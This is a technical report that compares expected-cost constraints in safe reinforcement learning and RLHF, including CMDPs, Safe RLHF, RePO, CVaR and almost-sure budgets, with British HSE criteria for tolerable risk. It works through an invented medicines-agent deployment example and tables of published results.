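# What counts as acceptably safe when AI constraints hold only on average

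## Average safety, acceptable risk and an example

Developers who want an AI system to be useful and safe often train it under a limit on average harm. They choose a measure of harm, set a budget for it, and adjust the system until its expected harm stays within that budget. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical sites and aircraft rarely look only at the average. They also consider how much risk the most exposed person bears, how often an accident could kill many people at once, and whether the operator could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. A system can stay within its average limit and still do badly on any of these, because very different patterns of harm can have the same average.

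### Agents, policies, costs and expected values

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. AI agents are among the more autonomous of these systems. Someone gives an agent a goal, such as keeping a patient's prescriptions up to date, and it carries out the steps with little supervision. It might read the patient's records, send a request to the pharmacy and move an appointment that clashes.

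In machine learning, a policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each of several actions, in every situation the agent may meet. Training changes the policy. A cost is a number the developer assigns to a bad outcome so that training can discourage it. Developers choose their own scales. One might count 1 for a death and 0 for everything else, while another might also give small numbers to injuries and missed doses.

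Nobody knows in advance what a particular action will cost, so developers work with its expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. To find it, multiply each possible cost *c* by its probability *p* and add up the results:

E[C] = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of incurring a cost of 50 and otherwise incurs none. Its expected cost is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, the same as that of an action that incurs a cost of exactly 0.05 every time. Training under a budget limits the expected cost, E[C], while the agent pursues its goal. This limit applies equally to both actions, even though the first occasionally causes a disaster and the second causes only a small, steady nuisance.

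### Risk as probability and severity

The word "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among other senses, an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. Safety regulators usually combine probability and severity, as the EU AI Act does in its definition of risk. Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did the same in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which still influences the field and describes risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together".

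HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) uses "hazard" for the potential of a thing to do harm and "risk" for the chance that someone suffers that harm. An agent with authority over insulin doses is a hazard whatever its error rate, but the size of the risk depends on how often it errs, who checks its work and how frail its users are.

Neither definition of risk settles how to combine probability with severity. The obvious way is to multiply them. HSE called a cost multiplied by the probability of incurring it a "detriment", and saw the appeal of adding up detriments to compare, say, nuclear power with fossil fuels. But it concluded that nobody had agreed on the accounting conventions such sums would need. Instead, it stated the chance per year, about *x*, of an accident killing about *y* people. This keeps the two numbers separate, so a reader can tell a likely small accident from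 an unlikely large one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly caution that a single score for the most capable AI systems makes comparison easy but can leave out the uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

### What an average leaves out

The choice of group over which a risk is averaged can make the figure useless. HSE wrote, for example, that it would be meaningless to put the national average risk of dying in a hang-glider at one in twenty million, because nearly all the people counted do not hang-glide. The relevant figure is the average risk among people who hang-glide.

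Gas safety in Britain is a real example. Between 1994/5 and 1998/9, the public's yearly risk of death from gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, averaged 1 in 1,510,000, which HSE would ordinarily regard as too low to worry about. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on their heating systems, which put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and said openly that concern of this kind in effect overrides the averaged numbers.

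Averages are also easy to shift without making anybody safer. After a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, the inspector, Michael Barnes, suggested a limit on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, arguing that the result depended entirely on which workers the operator counted. An operator could lower the average by including office staff and contractors who never go near the reactor.

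An average can also hide the timing of deaths. Over enough years, one catastrophe and a steady series of small accidents can produce the same yearly figure. HSE observed that we tend to take many separate accidental deaths less seriously than one event that kills the same number. When it wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads, mostly in ones and twos, and this deterred few people from driving. HSE explained the difference partly by the other damage a large accident does. Chernobyl killed people and also disrupted a region, destroyed a plant and spread fear across borders. Large accidents also raise questions about who was responsible for safety, which scattered deaths seldom do.

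### Tolerable and acceptable

"Tolerable" and "acceptable" are near-synonyms in ordinary English, but HSE deliberately distinguished them after the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station. In 1986 the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk and that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. Until then, many experts had thought the numbers too difficult for the public to understand.

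An acceptable risk, as HSE uses the term, is one that we are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". A tolerable risk is one we live with for the sake of a benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly. We don't regard it as negligible, and we expect the people in charge to keep it under review and reduce it further if they can. HSE later added that the willingness to live with a risk is society's as a whole, so a risk can be tolerable even if some people would never agree to have it imposed on them. Its framework has three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE rules them out whatever the benefits, outside exceptional circumstances. Tolerable risks are in the middle, and "broadly acceptable" risks are at the bottom, so low that the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions.

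Although the framework is old, HSE states on its website that the principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the guidelines its inspectors use to judge whether a firm has done enough, but it did not intend to change the principles.

The distinction matters for any system that works to a fixed budget. Once the expected cost is under the ceiling, training gives the system no further incentive to reduce harm. If a risk is merely tolerable, however, the operator must still show what the risk is, monitor it and look for ways to reduce it. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on what people get in return as well as on its size. HSE thought that the final judgement belonged to the people who bear the risk, informed by the best available technical advice, rather than to experts alone.

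This report compares four criteria for acceptable risk. An expected-cost budget limits the harm a system causes, averaged over tasks, situations and chance. An individual risk limit caps the yearly probability that a particular person, or a defined kind of person, dies or suffers serious harm. A societal risk curve, or F-N curve, shows the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people, for each value of *N*, and a regulator can set a line that the curve must not cross. Reasonable practicability, known to British engineers as ALARP, is a duty to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost too much for the safety gained.

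### One budget, three deployments

The following example is invented, and its numbers are round for convenience. A company runs an AI agent that manages medicines and appointments for 10 million users. Each user brings it 1,000 tasks a year. The company has trained the agent under a budget of one expected death per 10 million tasks, and the agent uses the whole budget. The arithmetic for a year is short:

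- 10 million users × 1,000 tasks = 10 billion tasks
- 10 billion tasks ÷ 10 million tasks per expected death = 1,000 expected deaths
- 1,000 expected deaths ÷ 10 million users = an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per user

For scale, 1 in 10,000 was about the average yearly risk of dying in a British traffic accident when HSE drew up its comparisons. The example counts only the deaths that the agent causes. It leaves out injuries and the deaths that the agent prevents, which could outnumber those it causes. HSE noted that electricity, for instance, kills some people every year and saves many more.

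In Deployment A, every user runs the same 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and the deaths are independent. For example, the agent might very occasionally misread a label, and the error could affect any user. The expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000. The standard deviation is about 32, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the actual number falls between 940 and 1,060.

In Deployment B, 1% of users face all the risk. Suppose the agent's only fatal mistakes are misjudged doses for people with impaired kidneys. There are 100,000 such users, each with a 1 in 100 chance of dying from an error in a given year, again independently. Expected deaths are 100,000 × 1/100 = 1,000 a year. The other 9.9 million users face no risk, and the average over everybody is still 1 in 10,000. In HSE's comparisons, 1 in 100 is the yearly risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend.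 An exposed user who stays with the service for ten years has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of dying from an error.

The problem that HSE saw in Barnes's average is more acute here. If the company signs up another 10 million users who face no risk and bring 1,000 tasks each, the number of tasks doubles to 20 billion while the expected deaths stay at 1,000. The rate falls to one death per 20 million tasks, so the company is now using half its budget, but the people with impaired kidneys are in as much danger as before.

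In Deployment C, nearly all years pass without a death, but each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a shared fault, such as a bad update that corrupts dosing instructions, kills 100,000 users. Every user is equally likely to be among them. The expected number of deaths per year is 1/100 × 100,000 = 1,000. Each user's annual risk is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance of being among its victims, or 1/100 × 100,000/10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000, the same as in Deployment A. By comparison, the worst post-war accident in Western Europe that HSE could cite, the overtopping of an Italian dam in 1963, killed more than 2,000 people.

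| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average yearly risk per user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly risk to the most exposed user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 940 to 1,060 | 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Deaths in a 1-in-100 bad year | about 1,070 | about 1,070 | 100,000 |

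The deployments agree in the first two rows because expected values add. If pᵢ is the yearly probability that the agent kills user *i*, the expected number of deaths is the sum of all ten million pᵢ, whether or not the deaths are independent. For Deployments A and C, the sum has ten million terms of 0.0001. For Deployment B, it has 100,000 terms of 0.01 and 9.9 million zeros. Moving risk from one user to another doesn't change the sum, as long as one user's risk rises by as much as the other's falls. Having users live or die in the same event doesn't change it either, but it does affect the spread. The standard deviation of the yearly death count is about 9,950 in Deployment C, some 300 times what it is in Deployment A.

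Yearly death counts would not help the company much either. They look almost the same in Deployments A and B, so the company would have to find out who died to tell them apart. In both, the count exceeds 1,000 in about half of all years by chance. Deployment C exceeds 1,000 in only one year out of 100, so it has the best record of the three by that measure. It has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of running for ten years without a single death.

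## What an expected-cost budget promises

The standard model for training under an average limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It limits only the expected total cost, so training would not favour Deployment A over B or C.

### The formula and where it came from

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states. At each step *t* it takes an action aₜ in a state sₜ and collects a reward, and the state and action together set the odds of each possible next state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent learns by trial and error which policy brings the highest expected total reward. A CMDP adds a cost at each step and a limit *d* on the expected total:

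maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Each sum runs over the steps of an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. A developer can add further costs, each with its own limit.

Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Linear programming can find the best policy when the problem is small and its probabilities are known, but neural networks needed other methods. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced one in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) and tested it on simulated robots. They were concerned with machines such as a factory arm that could injure people nearby while it learns. CPO changes the policy in small steps, and they proved a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit after any one step. The bound applies only to the expected cost,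 so a single episode can still have a far higher cost.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its responses, which usually mix helpfulness with harmfulness. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately, and trained a reward model *R* to score helpfulness and a cost model *C* to score harm. Harmful responses get positive costs and harmless ones get negative costs. The prompt *x* is the starting state, and the whole response *y* is a single action.

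They first wrote the safety requirement as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they put an average in its place:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Researchers therefore introduced constraints that hold only on average into language-model training as a substitute for a stricter rule. Human labellers judged 53.08% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training.

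### How training enforces the limit

Training turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. It looks for the policy that scores highest on E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. In Safe RLHF, the training loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The training program updates a running average of the costs and compares it with *d*.
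4. It adjusts the model to increase reward minus λ times cost.
5. It raises λ if the average cost is above *d*, lowers λ if it is below, and starts again.

In the first round Dai and colleagues set *d* to 0 and started λ at 1. With their settings, an average cost of 5 would raise λ to about 1.05 in one update, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.95. They also rescaled the two goals so that cost gets λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight, which is half when λ is 1 and about 9% when λ is 0.1.

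Cost influences the model only through λ, so the pressure to reduce harm fades once the average is within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the policy that maximises reward alone already meets the budget, the best λ is zero and cost drops out of the objective. Otherwise, the best λ is the value at which expected cost equals the budget. (The paper calls λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", which is relevant to reasonable practicability.) A developer should therefore expect the finished model to use its whole budget, as the medicines agent does, unless the most helpful model would have stayed within it anyway.

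Dai and colleagues regard this easing as an advantage. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and they wanted to avoid that extreme. In their third round the model was already safe enough, so training mostly improved helpfulness while holding harmlessness steady. They tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable weight.

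The formula is still widely used. *BSO* (2026) presents constrained optimisation as the natural way to formulate safety alignment, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' version as its test case for language models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to conversations with no fixed length. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, does not change the model's weights. It estimates λ from a small set of prompts, then uses reward minus λ times cost to choose among several candidate responses. In robotics, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a CMDP to machines that learn while they operate.

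### What the expectation averages over

The symbol E covers several kinds of averaging, and harm can be concentrated within any of them.

Within an episode, the formula adds up the costs of the steps, so ten small mishaps count as much as one mishap ten times the size. Discounting also gives later harms less weight. With γ at 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same cost at the start.

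Episodes also differ from one another, because chance affects where the agent starts and how its surroundings respond. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports an example from simulated navigation with a budget of 25 per episode. Policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, but the worst 10% of their episodes averaged 139, so those episodes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total cost.

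For a language model, the average also depends on which prompts the developer includes. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of 4 on dangerous requests and −2 on all others. If a third of the prompts are dangerous, the mean is 0. If a tenth are, the mean is −1.4, even though the model behaves the same way. HSE had the same objection to averaging risk over a nuclear plant's workers. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts every round, adding ones that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. That is sensible for training, but it means that an average of zero doesn't represent the same level of safety from one round to the next.

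The formula counts users only through the prompts they send, so one person who sends 1,000 prompts has as much influence on the average as 1,000 people who send one each. In Deployment B, people with impaired kidneys account for 1% of the tasks, so their death rate has a weight of 1% in the average. The company could give them a separate cost and limit, since a CMDP allows several, but it would have to know beforehand that they were at risk.

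Finally, training itself involves chance. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Lagrangian methods guarantee the limit only on average across training iterations. Developers can't average the parameters of a large model, so they release one version, which may exceed the limit. Versions used during training can also do harm, so *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training, including those used only to collect feedback, to meet the constraints with high probability.

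### What "high probability" usually means

A reader might take "safe with high probability" to mean that a harmful response is unlikely. In this literature it often means that the *average* is probably within the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, state their guarantee as follows:

Pr(E[C] ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

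Here τ is the limit and δ is the developer's tolerance for error, such as 5%. The probability outside the brackets reflects randomness in which data are collected. The expectation inside still averages over prompts and responses.

HC-RLHF splits the data in two. It trains a candidate model on the first part, under a pessimistic version of the cost limit. It then measures the candidate's costs on the second part and calculates an upper confidence bound for their mean. If the bound is within the original limit, the method returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to an earlier model.

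A model can pass this test even if nearly half of its responses are harmful. Suppose the limit is 0 and the developer tests 10,000 responses, whose costs have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound on the mean is −0.05 + 1.645 × 2/√10,000, or about −0.017, so the model passes. If the costs follow a bell curve, 49% of its responses are harmful. Testing more responses would give the developer a more precise estimate of the mean but would not make the responses any safer.

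Vignola and colleagues also promise safety with high probability throughout learning, meaning that the policy in every training episode has an *expected* cost of at most *d*. This is hard to guarantee for a robot that has not yet learned how its body moves, and it prevents a long run of dangerous policies. But the cost of any one episode can still exceed *d*. Preventing that, or limiting how often it happens, requires a different kind of constraint.

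### What a limit on the mean does guarantee

When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean also limits how often large costs occur. Suppose the expected cost is at most *d*, and a cost of *k* times *d* or more has probability *p*. Those cases alone contribute at least *p* × *kd* to the mean. Since the whole mean is no more than *d*, *p* cannot exceed 1/*k*. This is Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k

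With a budget of 25 per episode, for instance, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. This guarantee holds for any distribution of non-negative costs, even an unknown one. The costs for Vignola and colleagues' robots are never negative, so the guarantee applies to them.

This guarantee is weak, and Deployments B and C are as bad as it allows. The company's budget amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 100,000 or more deaths in a year, 100 times the budget, is at most 1 in 100, which is the chance in Deployment C. The inequality also applies across users. Their average risk is 1 in 10,000, so at most 1% of them can face a risk at least 100 times as high, or 1 in 100, and in Deployment B 1% do. The budget would even permit a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 10 million users, because that also comes to 1,000 expected deaths.

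Negative costs remove even this protection. Suppose 99% of a model's responses cost 1, which makes them harmful, and the other 1% cost −99. The mean is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 with nearly all its responses on the wrong side of the line. If the developer knows that no cost can fall below some value −*b*, a version of the inequality survives:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ (d + b)/(t + b), for any t above d

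With *d* = 0 and *b* = 10, up to two-thirds of responses could cost 5 or more. Safe RLHF uses signed costs, so its users get only this weaker guarantee.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in practice and called it "safety compensation". In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though its second response is harmful. The extra harmlessness of the first response offsets that harm in the average but does nothing for the person who received the second.

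To test whether training would correct such a model, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the expected-cost limit did not make the model any safer, as expected from how the multiplier works. They repeated the comparison on prompt sets where the starting average was near zero or above it, with five training runs for each. When training under the expected-cost limit ended, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe.

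Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost *C* with max{C, 0}. A harmless response then counts as exactly zero, however harmless it is, and cannot offset a harmful one. The objective becomes:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ E[max{C(x, y), 0}]

In the two-prompt example, the penalised quantity rises from −2.5 to (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. This quantity reaches zero only if the model has no chance of giving a harmful response. RePO trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe, and on helpfulness minus the weighted cost when it is not. The weight, λ, never falls during training, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it manageable.

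The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and then for safety. A cost model scored responses to one set of prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged responses to a largely different set, so the two percentages in each row are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
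|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
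| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows are the clearest evidence of compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the same cost model classed 23% of the responses as unsafe. The evidence that RePO is the better method is good but less conclusive. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves, but at different learning rates. RePO also lowered the mean cost further, so some of its advantage may come from stronger training overall. It did not meet the strict rule it is designed to enforce, since 4% to 9% of its responses still had positive costs.

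*LACONIC* (2026) reports a similar effect when Lagrangian training was used to shorten a model's answers. The cost rose in proportion to length and was negative for answers within the budget, so whenever λ was above zero, training rewarded shortening every answer, even those already within the budget. In one experiment on a small mathematics model, answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accuracy dropped from 40% to 8% before training recovered.

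Later safety research has not settled on Peng and colleagues' remedy. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) agree that an average is only one statistic of the costs, and constrain the whole distribution instead. Pandit and colleagues' method, CS-RLHF, also uses a rectified penalty but applies it to the mean. It penalises max{E[C] − d, 0}, where C is the cost and d the limit, while RePO penalises E[max{C, 0}]. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so with a limit of 0 the CS-RLHF penalty would be zero. CS-RLHF's cost scores run from 0 to 1, which prevents very negative scores from offsetting harm. Even so, nine responses that score 0 and one that scores 1 average 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1.

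### Why developers still use averages

Pandit and colleagues chose to constrain the mean because, they argue, enforcing safety on every sample would mean constraining the worst case over all possible responses, and training would become "brittle" because it would depend on the largest violation. Cost models also make mistakes, which is one reason to take this argument seriously. The final cost model in Safe RLHF classified about 86% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues describe a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says to call a locksmith or wait, yet Safe RLHF's cost model scored it as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. A rule that forbids any positive cost score would train the model to avoid such responses, while a few such errors would barely change an average.

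Averages are also easier to train on, because reward and cost are then both expectations and the same sampling methods can improve both. The Lagrangian method has sound theory behind it, as long as some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this theory will very likely fail for strict constraints on every response, which is partly why they needed a different method. In practice, RePO also trains on an average, but one in which safe responses don't offset unsafe ones.

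Another advantage is that developers can estimate a mean from a sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, whereas no sample can show them the worst response a model might give. This advantage weakens when the harm is rare. To be 95% confident that the medicines agent causes no more than one death per 10 million tasks, the company would need to see about 30 million tasks in a row without a death. The test is practical for Deployment A because the service handles that many tasks in little more than a day. But it assumes that deaths are independent. In Deployment C, developers would learn almost nothing about what a bad update will do from 30 million safe tasks completed before it.

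A limit on average harm permits trade-offs between helpfulness and harm, but it caps the harm they can produce. Under ordinary RLHF with a single score, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) claims, on similar grounds, that constrained training gives a stronger guarantee than training on reward alone. That claim is fair for total harm, but the paper also holds that even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable, and a limit on the mean allows them.

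Pandit and colleagues also describe guarantees for each individual response, in their introduction, as essential against people who try to trick a model into misbehaving. Their case for averages is strongest as advice about training, and it does not establish that a developer should release any model whose average cost is low enough. HC-RLHF already trains a model and then tests it on separate data before release. A developer could keep that arrangement but test something other than the average cost.

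## Constraints on bad tails and single outcomes

A developer who distrusts the average can instead limit the cost in the worst share of episodes, limit the probability of a bad episode, or try to rule out bad episodes altogether. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives an example that shows how these options differ. A policy with a budget of 25 per episode incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within an expected-cost budget.

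### CVaR and chance constraints

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst given share of cases. For a share α:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes stay at or below. The worst tenth of the example's episodes all cost 100, so CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the budget. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible cost. CVaR covers the same randomness as the mean, but low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones only within the worst share. For example, a worst tenth made up of five episodes at 0 and five at 50 averages 25, which is within the budget.

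An expected-cost budget of *d* gives some control over the tail. If costs cannot be negative, CVaR is at most *d*/α, by the same reasoning as in Markov's inequality. A budget of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average up to 250. To guarantee that those episodes average at most 25 by limiting the mean alone, a developer would have to cut the budget to 2.5.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a stated level *k*:

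P(C > k) ≤ δ

With *k* at 25, the example passes if δ is 10% and fails if δ is 5%. The constraint does not measure how bad the bad episodes are. If they cost 10,000 each instead of 100, the probability is still 10%, but CVaR rises to 10,000. A CVaR limit is stricter, because if the worst tenth of episodes averages 25 or less, at most a tenth of episodes can cost more than 25.

In robotics, a chance constraint often limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this version quite challenging to solve directly. Researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than this expected number, so a low enough limit guarantees that the chance constraint is met.

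Guaranteeing a chance constraint by limiting the average number of unsafe steps requires extra caution. For a 5% chance constraint, the policy must average no more than 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. If each bad episode contains 100 unsafe steps, that limit allows only one bad episode in 2,000, while the chance constraint itself allows one in 20. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

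### Budgets that hold in every episode

An almost-sure budget requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1:

P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found a way to train for this with ordinary reinforcement learning. They add one number to the agent's state, the budget it has left. Without discounting, this number starts at *d* and falls by the cost of each step:

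z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)

While *z* is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once *z* is negative, a large penalty replaces the reward at every step. The policy can therefore take more risk when plenty of budget remains and less when little is left. The usual CMDP policy depends only on the current state, which does not include the costs already incurred.

Sootla and colleagues proved that with an infinite penalty, a policy that solves the new problem with a finite objective value stays within the budget with probability one. Real training needs a finite penalty, so the guarantee holds only approximately. On one task they used a penalty of 200, and values of 10,000 or more produced extra outliers, which they attributed to numerical problems. In tests on a simple pendulum, every episode stayed within the budget. On a harder navigation benchmark, a few episodes exceeded it,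 and in a few others the policy gave up reward to stay safe, which lowered its average performance. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training.

Their experiments include a small-scale version of Deployment B, using a double pendulum. Methods that limit expected cost produced policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was within the budget, but the risk depended heavily on where an episode started. The researchers also tried a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes as a less demanding substitute for an almost-sure budget, but a significant number of outliers remained.

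The remaining budget is harder to use when the limit applies to expected cost. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, explain that tracking the exact remaining budget works in deterministic environments but not in those that involve chance. One unlucky step can leave less budget than even the safest continuation is expected to use, and then no permitted action remains. They track a different quantity instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites algorithms for constraints that must hold almost surely at every step, along with proofs that such problems can be computationally hard.

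### Five algorithms and their worst episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming measured how well standard methods control the tail. They tested five algorithms that limit only expected cost on three simulated tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes.

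| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
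| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine policies is safe in the tail. Eight also exceeded the budget on average, so they had already failed the constraint they trained under. Only CPO met that constraint, making it the only clear case of an acceptable average despite an unsafe tail. It collected about a ninth as much reward as the three best performers.

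The researchers then tried four ways to tighten the constraint on PointGoal1, and repeated two of them on PointButton1:

- A learned predictor estimated whether the robot could still avoid a violation, and training pursued reward only where it could.
- The remaining budget became part of the state, as in Sauté RL.
- The Lagrange multiplier responded to the worst of the ten most recent episodes, or to their mean plus a margin for spread, instead of the mean alone.
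- The cost model predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action, and training penalised the upper part of it.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the robots stopped doing the task and reward fell towards zero, but they did not become safe. In the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1, cost still averaged more than about 130. This evidence comes from 38 training runs, one per configuration. Only 17 of the results, including one unconstrained policy for reference, had the full set of measurements after training.

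The tail was much easier to control on simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. A method called OQ-SAC, which combines a CVaR penalty with more adventurous exploration, kept the tail within the budget in every run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. The CVaR penalty may not have been necessary, because a version that penalised mean cost instead also kept the tail within the budget on both tasks where the researchers tried it.

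In some cases, lowering the average budget was enough to control tail costs. On the HalfCheetah robot, SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 had an average tail cost of 597. With a training budget of 10, the tail cost was zero in the only run, but that run's reward was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes but in only 7% of its PointButton1 episodes. Their explanation is plausible, but at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The data are also limited, with most results based on three training runs and each tail estimate on ten episodes.

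One of the smaller tests shows why the choice between CVaR and a chance constraint matters. With two hazards on the course, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, which would satisfy a chance constraint that lets 10% of episodes exceed it. But the other 6% exceeded it by so much that CVaR was 116.

### Aiming for zero violations

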